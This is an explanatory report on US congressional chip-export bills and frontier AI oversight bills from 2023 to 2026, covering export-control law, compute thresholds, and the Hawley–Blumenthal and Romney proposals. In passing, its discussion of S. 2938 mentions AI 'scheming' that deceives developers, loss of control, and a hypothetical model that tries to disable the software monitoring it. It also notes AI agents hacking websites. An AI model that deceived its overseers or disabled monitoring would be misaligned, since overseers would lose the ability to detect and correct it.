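# Chip-export bills and domestic frontier AI oversight bills in the US Congress, 2023–2026

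## What the two kinds of AI bill do and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed two kinds of bill about the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A chip-export bill restricts, sets conditions on or tracks the sale or remote use of advanced AI chips outside the United States, or the sale of the machines that make them. China is the usual target. A domestic oversight bill puts duties on American developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Depending on the bill, a developer would need a licence, or would have to test its models, open them to auditors or report dangerous incidents.

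*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that congressional leaders cleared three chip-export bills in early December 2026 to be added to the annual defense bill. None of the three was law yet. The leading oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, still had no date for a committee vote when it was last in the news.

Congress long ago gave the executive branch broad power over exports, and an agency with staff, forms and penalties uses that power every day. Congress has not granted similar power over how companies train or release models in the United States. A chip-export bill therefore mostly directs an existing system, while an oversight bill has to create one first.

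### Export controls before any new bill

The main law behind US chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense law. The Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, says the president "shall control" exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls day to day. The Act lets the department keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, attach conditions, suspend or revoke licences, and make exceptions.

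The executive branch's power over exports comes from Congress, which the Constitution puts in charge of foreign commerce. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the modern practice of delegating this power back to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. For decades, the laws that delegated it had expiry dates. The 1979 export law lapsed in 2001, and the executive branch then kept the system running under a declared national emergency. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take public comments, so the agency can change policy in a day.

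It did so in the winter of 2025–26. In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, as the think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) recounts. On 8 December the president announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January, effective the same day. The rule had officials review applications to sell such chips to China case by case, replacing a "presumption of denial" under which they would normally have rejected them.

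Congress did not vote on the rule or its conditions. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, keep shipments to China to no more than half of what it ships to US customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is no longer the default.

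A chip-export bill would turn some of these choices into duties. Representative Gregory Meeks's RESTRICT Act would prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips to "countries of concern", with an exception for approved US buyers abroad. This summary comes from the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's running list of selected AI bills. A bill can also require the executive to loosen controls. Another on the list would exempt certain chip exports to Israel from licensing. Or Congress can leave the decision with the agency but require advance notice. The 2018 Act already requires Commerce to notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before it licenses certain sales to governments that the State Department has found to support terrorism, a group that does not include China.

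The objection to writing chip limits into law is that chips change faster than statutes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made this case for the H200 rule in the agency's press release: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology". A number that Congress sets one year may make no sense three years later, and only another act of Congress can fix it. Supporters of the bills can answer that the administration changed its view of selling the H200 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, although the chip stayed the same. A bill can also compromise by setting a time limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three measures cleared in December, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal describes it.

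### Total processing performance and the licensing line

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The October 2023 version of the control list, in the Federal Register (2023), gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, typically twice as fast when the length halves, so multiplying speed by length makes different formats comparable. If the formats still give different results, the highest one counts.

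Many AI chips can run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and manufacturers often advertise this "sparse" performance. BIS counts only "dense" performance, which is measured without skipping.

Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200 with sparsity, and the dense figure is half that, 1,979. These figures count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so they already include the formula's factor of 2, and the result is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. Analysts at Bernstein Research also arrived at 15,832, the South China Morning Post reported.

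The 2023 rule sets its main licensing threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A lower tier of the list covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the main threshold. Dividing by 1,600 instead gives IFP's figure of "almost 10x" the threshold.

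Blackwell chips have a higher TPP. NVIDIA gives their speed for boards of eight chips, so the figures below are NVIDIA's divided by eight. The last column shows how BIS has treated direct exports to buyers in China since January 2026, when it set a second threshold at a TPP of 21,000.

| Chip | Dense speed, trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Licence policy for China |
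|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 | case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 7.5 | presumption of denial |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 11.3 | presumption of denial |

The January rule also allows case-by-case review only for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, which is unrelated to the TPP threshold of 4,800. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country still face a presumption of denial.

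TPP is a rough guide to what a buyer can do with a chip, and a bill that copies the TPP threshold has the same weakness. IFP points out that buyers network chips by the thousand, so performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. It estimates that the H200 delivers about 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar when both use 8-bit numbers, which developers still used for most training at the end of 2025. The gap looks much wider in the table because the B300's score is based on 4-bit arithmetic.

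### Why no agency can license a frontier model

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The 2018 Act covers items that cross a border or are transferred abroad, plus a short list of activities by Americans anywhere, such as work on missiles, chemical weapons or foreign military intelligence. Training a model in Texas and offering it to customers in Ohio is not an export, so a company needs no licence from BIS to do it.

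The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended export-control law to AI models once. In January 2025 it announced controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The controls dealt with the spread of weights around the world and gave no official a say over whether a model was safe enough to release in the United States.

No general statute fills the gap. When Steptoe updated its list in August 2026, the only enacted law on it was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The list is selective, so a pending bill on it is better evidence. That bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the building of AI data centres until Congress passes a law requiring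 the federal government to review AI products before release, a condition that would make little sense if such a law already existed.

Sponsors of an oversight bill therefore have to decide which companies the rule covers, which agency is in charge, what it may demand, and what happens to a company that refuses, all of which export law settled decades ago.

### What 10^26 operations means

Most of these bills cover a model or its developer when the computation used in training exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. It applies to the total computation in a training run, however many chips share the work, whereas TPP measures the speed of a single chip.

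A rule of thumb gives the total without any access to the data centre:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the parameters in use count.

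Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens would need the same number. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

At its peak dense speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, a single H200 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them would need 58 days, and in practice longer, because no training run keeps every chip at its peak. Only an organisation with a very large computing budget can reach the threshold, so it appeals to legislators who want to avoid regulating universities and small firms. But it measures the computation used in training and only indirectly a model's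 ability, and it may no longer catch the most capable models.

### From introduction to signature

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. It then receives a number, which starts with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. Sponsors often have a colleague introduce a matching bill in the other chamber. Any single member can introduce a bill, so its introduction is weak evidence that it will pass.

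The chamber then refers the bill to the committee of jurisdiction, which handles the bill's subject. Most bills go no further, because the chair decides what the committee takes up and doesn't have to explain a refusal. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold hearings and then meets for a "markup", where members amend the text and vote on it. A committee that approves a bill "reports" it to the full chamber.

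The House passes most contested bills by simple majority under terms that its Rules Committee sets, and it can pass uncontroversial ones more quickly with a two-thirds vote. The Senate also needs only a majority to pass a bill, but ending debate on it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Senate can avoid that vote by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

Both chambers must pass the same text. If their versions differ, one chamber can accept the other's version, or negotiators can write a compromise and both chambers vote on it. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

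A bill has to complete all of these steps within one two-year Congress. Otherwise it expires, however far it got, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce it under a new number. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027.

### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets defense policy for the coming year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. That record makes it a must-pass bill, so members try to attach measures that might never get floor time on their own. The Export Control Reform Act became law this way.

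For example, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* documents how the fiscal year 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, moved through the House. Seven subcommittees wrote their portions, the chairman put forward a full draft known as the chairman's mark, and the whole committee amended it at a markup. The bill then went through the Rules Committee to the floor, where members offered more amendments. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its text, while the Senate text was the version its committee had approved.

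The leaders of the two armed services committees then merge the versions in private, in recent years often without a formal conference committee. They can drop a provision that one chamber passed or add one that neither did. For a measure on another subject, they normally want the consent of the committee that handles it, which for export controls in the Senate is the Banking Committee. Both chambers then vote on the whole text, usually with no chance to amend it, so a member who opposes a chip provision has to vote against the entire defense bill.

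The plan to add three chip-export measures to the 2027 bill was already public in July 2026, when Beijing denounced it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to attach them. Faisal wrote the next day that the final text could appear within days. Congress still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it, with a month of the 119th Congress left.

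### Enacted, advanced, stalled

News reports often don't distinguish between these stages, and a headline that Congress has "moved to ban" something can refer to a committee vote. Three terms identify the stages more precisely.

- **Enacted**: the measure is law, either as a separate act or as part of a larger one such as the defense bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is enacted.
- **Advanced**: a committee has reported the measure, a chamber has passed it, or it has won a place in a version of the defense bill or clearance for the final text, but it is not law. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026 and was still waiting for the House that August.
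- **Stalled**: the measure has got no further than introduction and referral, or its authors published an outline and never turned it into a bill.

A measure can advance and still not become law, because negotiators cut it from the defense bill or because the Congress ends first. It keeps the label "advanced", since that is the furthest stage it reached.

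## The Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI models to get a federal licence. In the same short document they asked Congress to restrict exports of AI technology to China. They never introduced the licensing proposal as a bill. In September 2025 they instead introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would require developers to take part in government testing but would not let the government block a model's release because of the results.

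### The hearings of 2023

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At their first AI hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, according to the Senate's official record. He wanted an agency that could also "take that license away", Cheddar reported in *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*.

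Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed and asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under her approach, a company that screens job applicants with AI might have to test the system for bias, but nobody would need permission to train the underlying model.

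The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, agreed with Altman that a regulator was needed and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury lists the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin was less sure that Congress could create one quickly, and told the hearing that the founders had designed the Senate to "slow things down".

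The witnesses at the second hearing, on 25 July, were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Hawley asked them about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, the security of supply chains and the offshoring of jobs, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These questions concerned trade and competition as much as safety, and the framework that followed accommodated both.

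Hawley and Blumenthal announced their licensing framework on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Four days later they held a third hearing to discuss it. The witnesses were Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Blumenthal said at the start that his conversations with industry leaders, including Smith, had encouraged him.

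### One document with both kinds of measure

The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts. The first would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. This requirement combines elements of the two approaches argued for in May. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also monitor AI's effects on employment.

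The second part would let people harmed by AI sue, and would make clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230 as a defense. Section 230 is the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Under the third part, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models, hardware and related equipment from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. This is much broader than the chip-export bills of 2025 and 2026, which do not restrict the models themselves.

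The remaining two parts cover transparency and protections for consumers and children. Developers would have to disclose information about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety. They would also have to label deepfakes and give independent researchers access to data. People would have a right to know when AI makes a decision against them and to have a human review it. The senators wanted "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not say what the limits should be.

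Blumenthal called the framework a "blueprint" at the September hearing and said he and Hawley had circulated it for comment, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. The framework had no legal text for a committee to mark up, and it left open what makes a model "sophisticated", how long a licensing decision may take and what happens to a company that trains a model without a licence. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out that Congress would have to define the key terms before anyone could license AI developers. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill that year.

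Parts of the framework reappeared in later bills, often from other sponsors. The table gives the most relevant of these bills, mostly as Steptoe listed them in August 2026, and the furthest stage each has reached.

| Part of the framework | Later bill | Sponsors | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and oversight body | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938): compulsory testing | Hawley, Blumenthal | stalled |
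| Liability | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937): federal lawsuits over harm from AI systems | Durbin, Hawley | stalled |
| Liability: sexual deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz, Salazar | enacted |
| Liability: sexual deepfakes | DEFIANCE Act | Durbin, Ocasio-Cortez | advanced |
| Export controls | S. 321: ban on trade in AI technology with China | Hawley | stalled |
| Export controls | AI OVERWATCH Act: limits on chip sales | other members | advanced |
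| Transparency | AI Labeling Act (S. 4915) | Schatz, Curtis, Warner | stalled |
| Children | GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley, Blumenthal | advanced |

The framework seems to deserve little credit for the one enacted law, on sexual deepfakes, because these were one item in the framework's long list of harms and neither Hawley nor Blumenthal was the law's lead sponsor. Hawley's own export bill would cut off nearly all AI trade with China in both directions, and it did not advance. The export measure that did advance deals with chips, which BIS already controls. In July 2025 the two senators also introduced a liability bill against training AI on creators' work without permission, which Senator Hawley's office describes in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).

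Hawley and Blumenthal's own best result is the GUARD Act. The bill, announced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages (The Washington Times, 2025). The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, a release from Blumenthal's office.

### What S. 2938 would require

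The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use across state or national borders, including by taking steps to start a training run. But a system counts only if its developer "trained" it past the threshold, so it isn't clear what the bill requires of a company while a run is still below 10^26.

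The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but unlike a new BIS chip threshold, it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

Covered developers would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy and give the department anything it requests and needs to run the program. That could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how the company trained it. A company that breached either duty would be barred from deploying the system. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by publishing an open-source model. Using a model only inside the company would not count as deployment, but both duties would still apply.

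The penalty is a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, and the text sets no maximum. A company in violation for a year would owe at least $365 million.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would offer classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", with expert teams attacking the system the way a skilled adversary would, and then give the developer a formal report. The incidents include:

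- loss of control
- use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists
- threats to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who build or operate it
- serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market

Some of these definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically qualify. This breadth is mostly a nuisance in a research programme, but it could determine which models reach the market if Congress later copied the definition into a licensing law.

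Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest a new office, agency or budget if needed. The programme would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

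If the Energy Department took its full 90 days to start, it would have 270 days to test the models and write the first plan. S. 2938 leaves the licence proposed in 2023 for the department to recommend to a later Congress.

### How compulsory testing differs from a licence

Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until an agency grants a licence, which the agency can refuse, make conditional or later revoke. Compulsory testing requires a developer to let the government examine the model, but the result doesn't determine whether the developer may release it.

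A licensing agency could refuse to let a company sell a model that regularly tries to switch off the software monitoring it. Under S. 2938, if the Energy Department found this behaviour, the developer would receive a report of it but could release the model the next day, as long as it had taken part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for. Descriptions of the bill often blur this difference. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) refers to approval, but the bill does not require it. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* is closer in saying that developers would submit systems for testing before deployment, but the bill does not require the tests to be finished by then. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*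 (2025) more cautiously says developers would have to submit "product information" before deployment.

The two may differ less in practice. Chemical Facility Security News's *Review* (2025) concedes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become an active one. The bill's text gives this some support, since it never defines "participate", sets no deadline for finishing a test, and offers no appeal. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more material, and the company would face a seven-figure daily fine if it went ahead without answering.

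In 2026 other legislators made proposals that are closer to licensing than S. 2938 is. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that September that would let the government block releases. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, although a model would still be allowed until the government intervened.

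### In the Commerce Committee

Hawley introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as the only cosponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Judiciary subcommittee that held the 2023 hearings therefore has no say over when it gets a vote. In November 2025, the American Institute of Physics page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still showed one cosponsor. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed the referral as the latest action.

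The senators tried again in September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks. They wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, was working on a different bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

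On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in another subcommittee, where Blumenthal urged colleagues to support S. 2938. Hawley was mainly promoting a new liability bill (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, released her own framework, which includes federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Government testing had gained supporters, but S. 2938 remained stalled.

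### Objections to licensing and testing

Some opponents think existing law is enough. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Blumenthal had responded to a similar argument in 2023 by saying that the country has general laws against unfair business practices but still needs specific rules for medical devices and cars. At the 2026 hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm took a position in between. He thought consumer protection law and ordinary injury lawsuits could reach AI companies, but warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. He wanted Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless. Lawsuits don't require a licensing office, but they come after the damage, which makes them a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

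Republicans most often complain about delay. Senator Joni Ernst said at the same hearing that the United States must not "fall behind China", and Johnson has said that companies can regulate themselves. But developers already spend time on tests. Altman testified in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and Hawley says the administration already does some testing informally. "I'd like to put a little more process around it", he told reporters. If government tests ran alongside the company's own, the extra delay could be small, but S. 2938 doesn't guarantee that. A simple fix would be a deadline after which the company may go ahead even if the department hasn't finished.

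Another concern is regulatory capture. Established companies may use licensing to keep out rivals that can't afford the paperwork, or the agency may come to serve the companies it regulates. The first worry is natural when the head of a leading AI company asks for licensing. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports his answer, that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. The threshold of 10^26 operations roughly does that, but a small company that substantially modifies someone else's very large open model would also be a covered developer, with the same minimum fine as OpenAI. On the second worry, the 2023 framework had strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. S. 2938 has none, although its seven-year limit would at least force Congress to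 revisit the programme.

In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups use the capture argument to support regulation. They argue that if companies write their own safety rules, they have already captured the process. The groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation. S. 2938 would provide the evaluation but leave the standards for later.

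The hardest objection to answer may be that the Energy Department isn't equipped for the job. Its national laboratories have supercomputers and staff cleared for nuclear secrets, so it is a sensible place to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it is a much less obvious choice for judging harm to labour markets or civil liberties. The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News notes. Classified testing keeps results from the public, and for that reason Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, prefers the Commerce Department, so that AI safety is not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Supporters of S. 2938 can reply that no agency has this expertise yet and that testing is the way to build it. The bill partly addresses the problem by requiring the department's first plan to consider whether a new agency should take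 over.

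## The Romney-led framework on extreme AI risks

Seven months after Hawley and Blumenthal published their licensing outline, four other senators proposed a licence with a much narrower purpose. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) wanted developers of the largest AI models to guard against people using them to make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In December 2024 they turned the proposal into a bill, S. 5616, which replaced the licence with a power to block releases. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended 15 days later.

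### Four risks and only the largest models

The framework is a two-page attachment to a letter of 16 April 2024 published by the Office of Senator Reed (2024). The senators addressed the letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the three colleagues who led the Senate's AI working group with him. They acknowledged that AI might worsen fraud, bias and disinformation, but argued that a comprehensive law should cover catastrophic risks too. Romney had told a hearing in September 2023 that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

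The senators conceded that a dedicated person can already find online much of the information needed to make a weapon. They worried that a single tool could gather this knowledge and explain it to someone without training. They also quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had testified that a small group with powerful enough AI could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat in secret.

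The framework would cover a model only if it met two conditions. Its training must have used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It must also be either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialised biology model trained with a tenth of that computation would therefore not be covered, however dangerous it was. The sponsors presented the high threshold as an advantage. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, says that the framework covers only models "still yet to be developed".

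### From buying chips to releasing a model

Suppose an American company buys 60,000 H200 chips, trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it.

The seller, not the company, would have to report the purchase. The framework put this duty on anyone who sells or rents out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development. It suggested using the executive order's threshold, which was 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The 60,000 chips would exceed that, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second each, or 1.2 × 10^20 in total. The seller would also have to know and vet its customer, with particular care if the customer was foreign. If the company rented the chips instead, the cloud provider would report the usage. The company wouldn't need the government's permission to buy or rent them.

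The company would have to notify the oversight body before it started training. The cluster could finish the run in about 20 days at its theoretical top speed, or in about seven weeks at a more realistic 40% of that speed, so the model might be ready soon after the notice. The company would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing or leaking the model. The oversight body could require reports on both, but the company wouldn't need permission to train.

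The company would need a licence to release the model. The oversight body would evaluate the model and consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. It couldn't refuse a licence on the grounds that the model was biased or likely to put people out of work. The licences would come in tiers. If the risk was low, the company could publish the model for anyone to download. If the evaluators found that the model gave real help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, they could limit it to vetted customers or to restricted public use.

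The senators proposed no deadline for the evaluation, no appeal and no penalty. A company could also keep using an unlicensed model internally, because the licence applied only to release.

### Where to put the oversight body

The framework offered Congress four options:

- **An interagency body** modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Agencies would contribute their own specialists and have to coordinate their decisions.
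- **The Commerce Department**, which would use BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency.
- **The Energy Department**, for its national laboratories and experience with classified information.
- **A new agency**, on the grounds that the risks don't fit any existing agency's remit.

Each option would have required Congress to pass a law granting the powers. Each would also have required staff who understood both weapons and AI. The senators proposed borrowing experts in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security from other agencies and adding AI scientists and engineers.

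In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University criticised two of the framework's options. He said that Commerce and NIST are not set up as oversight agencies, and called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. He preferred the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. He is right about NIST but not about Commerce as a whole, since Commerce's BIS already issues export licences.

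### S. 5616 replaces the licence with a veto

Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024 with his three partners and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight other agencies, including BIS, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, and the bill would have authorised $50 million for it.

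| | April 2024 framework | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | the same, plus radiological |
| Large clusters | sellers and renters report large purchases or usage | owners report who owns the data centre and where it is |
| Customer checks | all customers, especially foreign ones | foreign customers only |
| Before training | notice to the oversight body | no notice |
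| During development | safeguards and cybersecurity, with possible reports | compulsory standards for both, with reports |
| Before release | government evaluation and a tiered licence | developer's own test, notice and a possible government review |
| Power over release | no release without a licence | release unless the office prohibits it |
| Penalties | none given | up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

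Under the bill, the company with 60,000 chips would itself have reported its data centre. The bill set the cut-off at 10^20 operations per second without specifying a number format. About 50,500 H200s reach that figure with 8-bit numbers, but only about 11,100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are needed with 4-bit numbers. BIS avoids this problem in its chip rules by using total processing performance.

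Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have had to record a foreign customer's name, its ultimate owners and where it would use the product. They would also have had to report customers who might threaten national security. But the bill counted any company organised under American law as a US person, whoever owned it, so a Chinese firm could apparently have avoided the checks by buying through a Delaware subsidiary.

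Dropping the notice before training left another gap. A cluster of 10,000 H200s has only a fifth of the capacity that triggered the data-centre report, but at top speed it can exceed 10^26 operations in about two months. The office might then have first learned of the model from the developer's reports on safety and security standards, and the bill left the timing of those reports to later regulations.

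To release the model, the company would have had to run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The test would have compared what a person could do with the model's help to what the same person could do without it. If the office chose to review the results, it would have had 90 days from accepting the company's notice. It could prohibit the release if it found that the model posed national security risks that the company had not sufficiently reduced. It would have had to explain its decision and, on request, review the model again within 90 days. The company could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days. The three stages in sequence would have taken about nine months.

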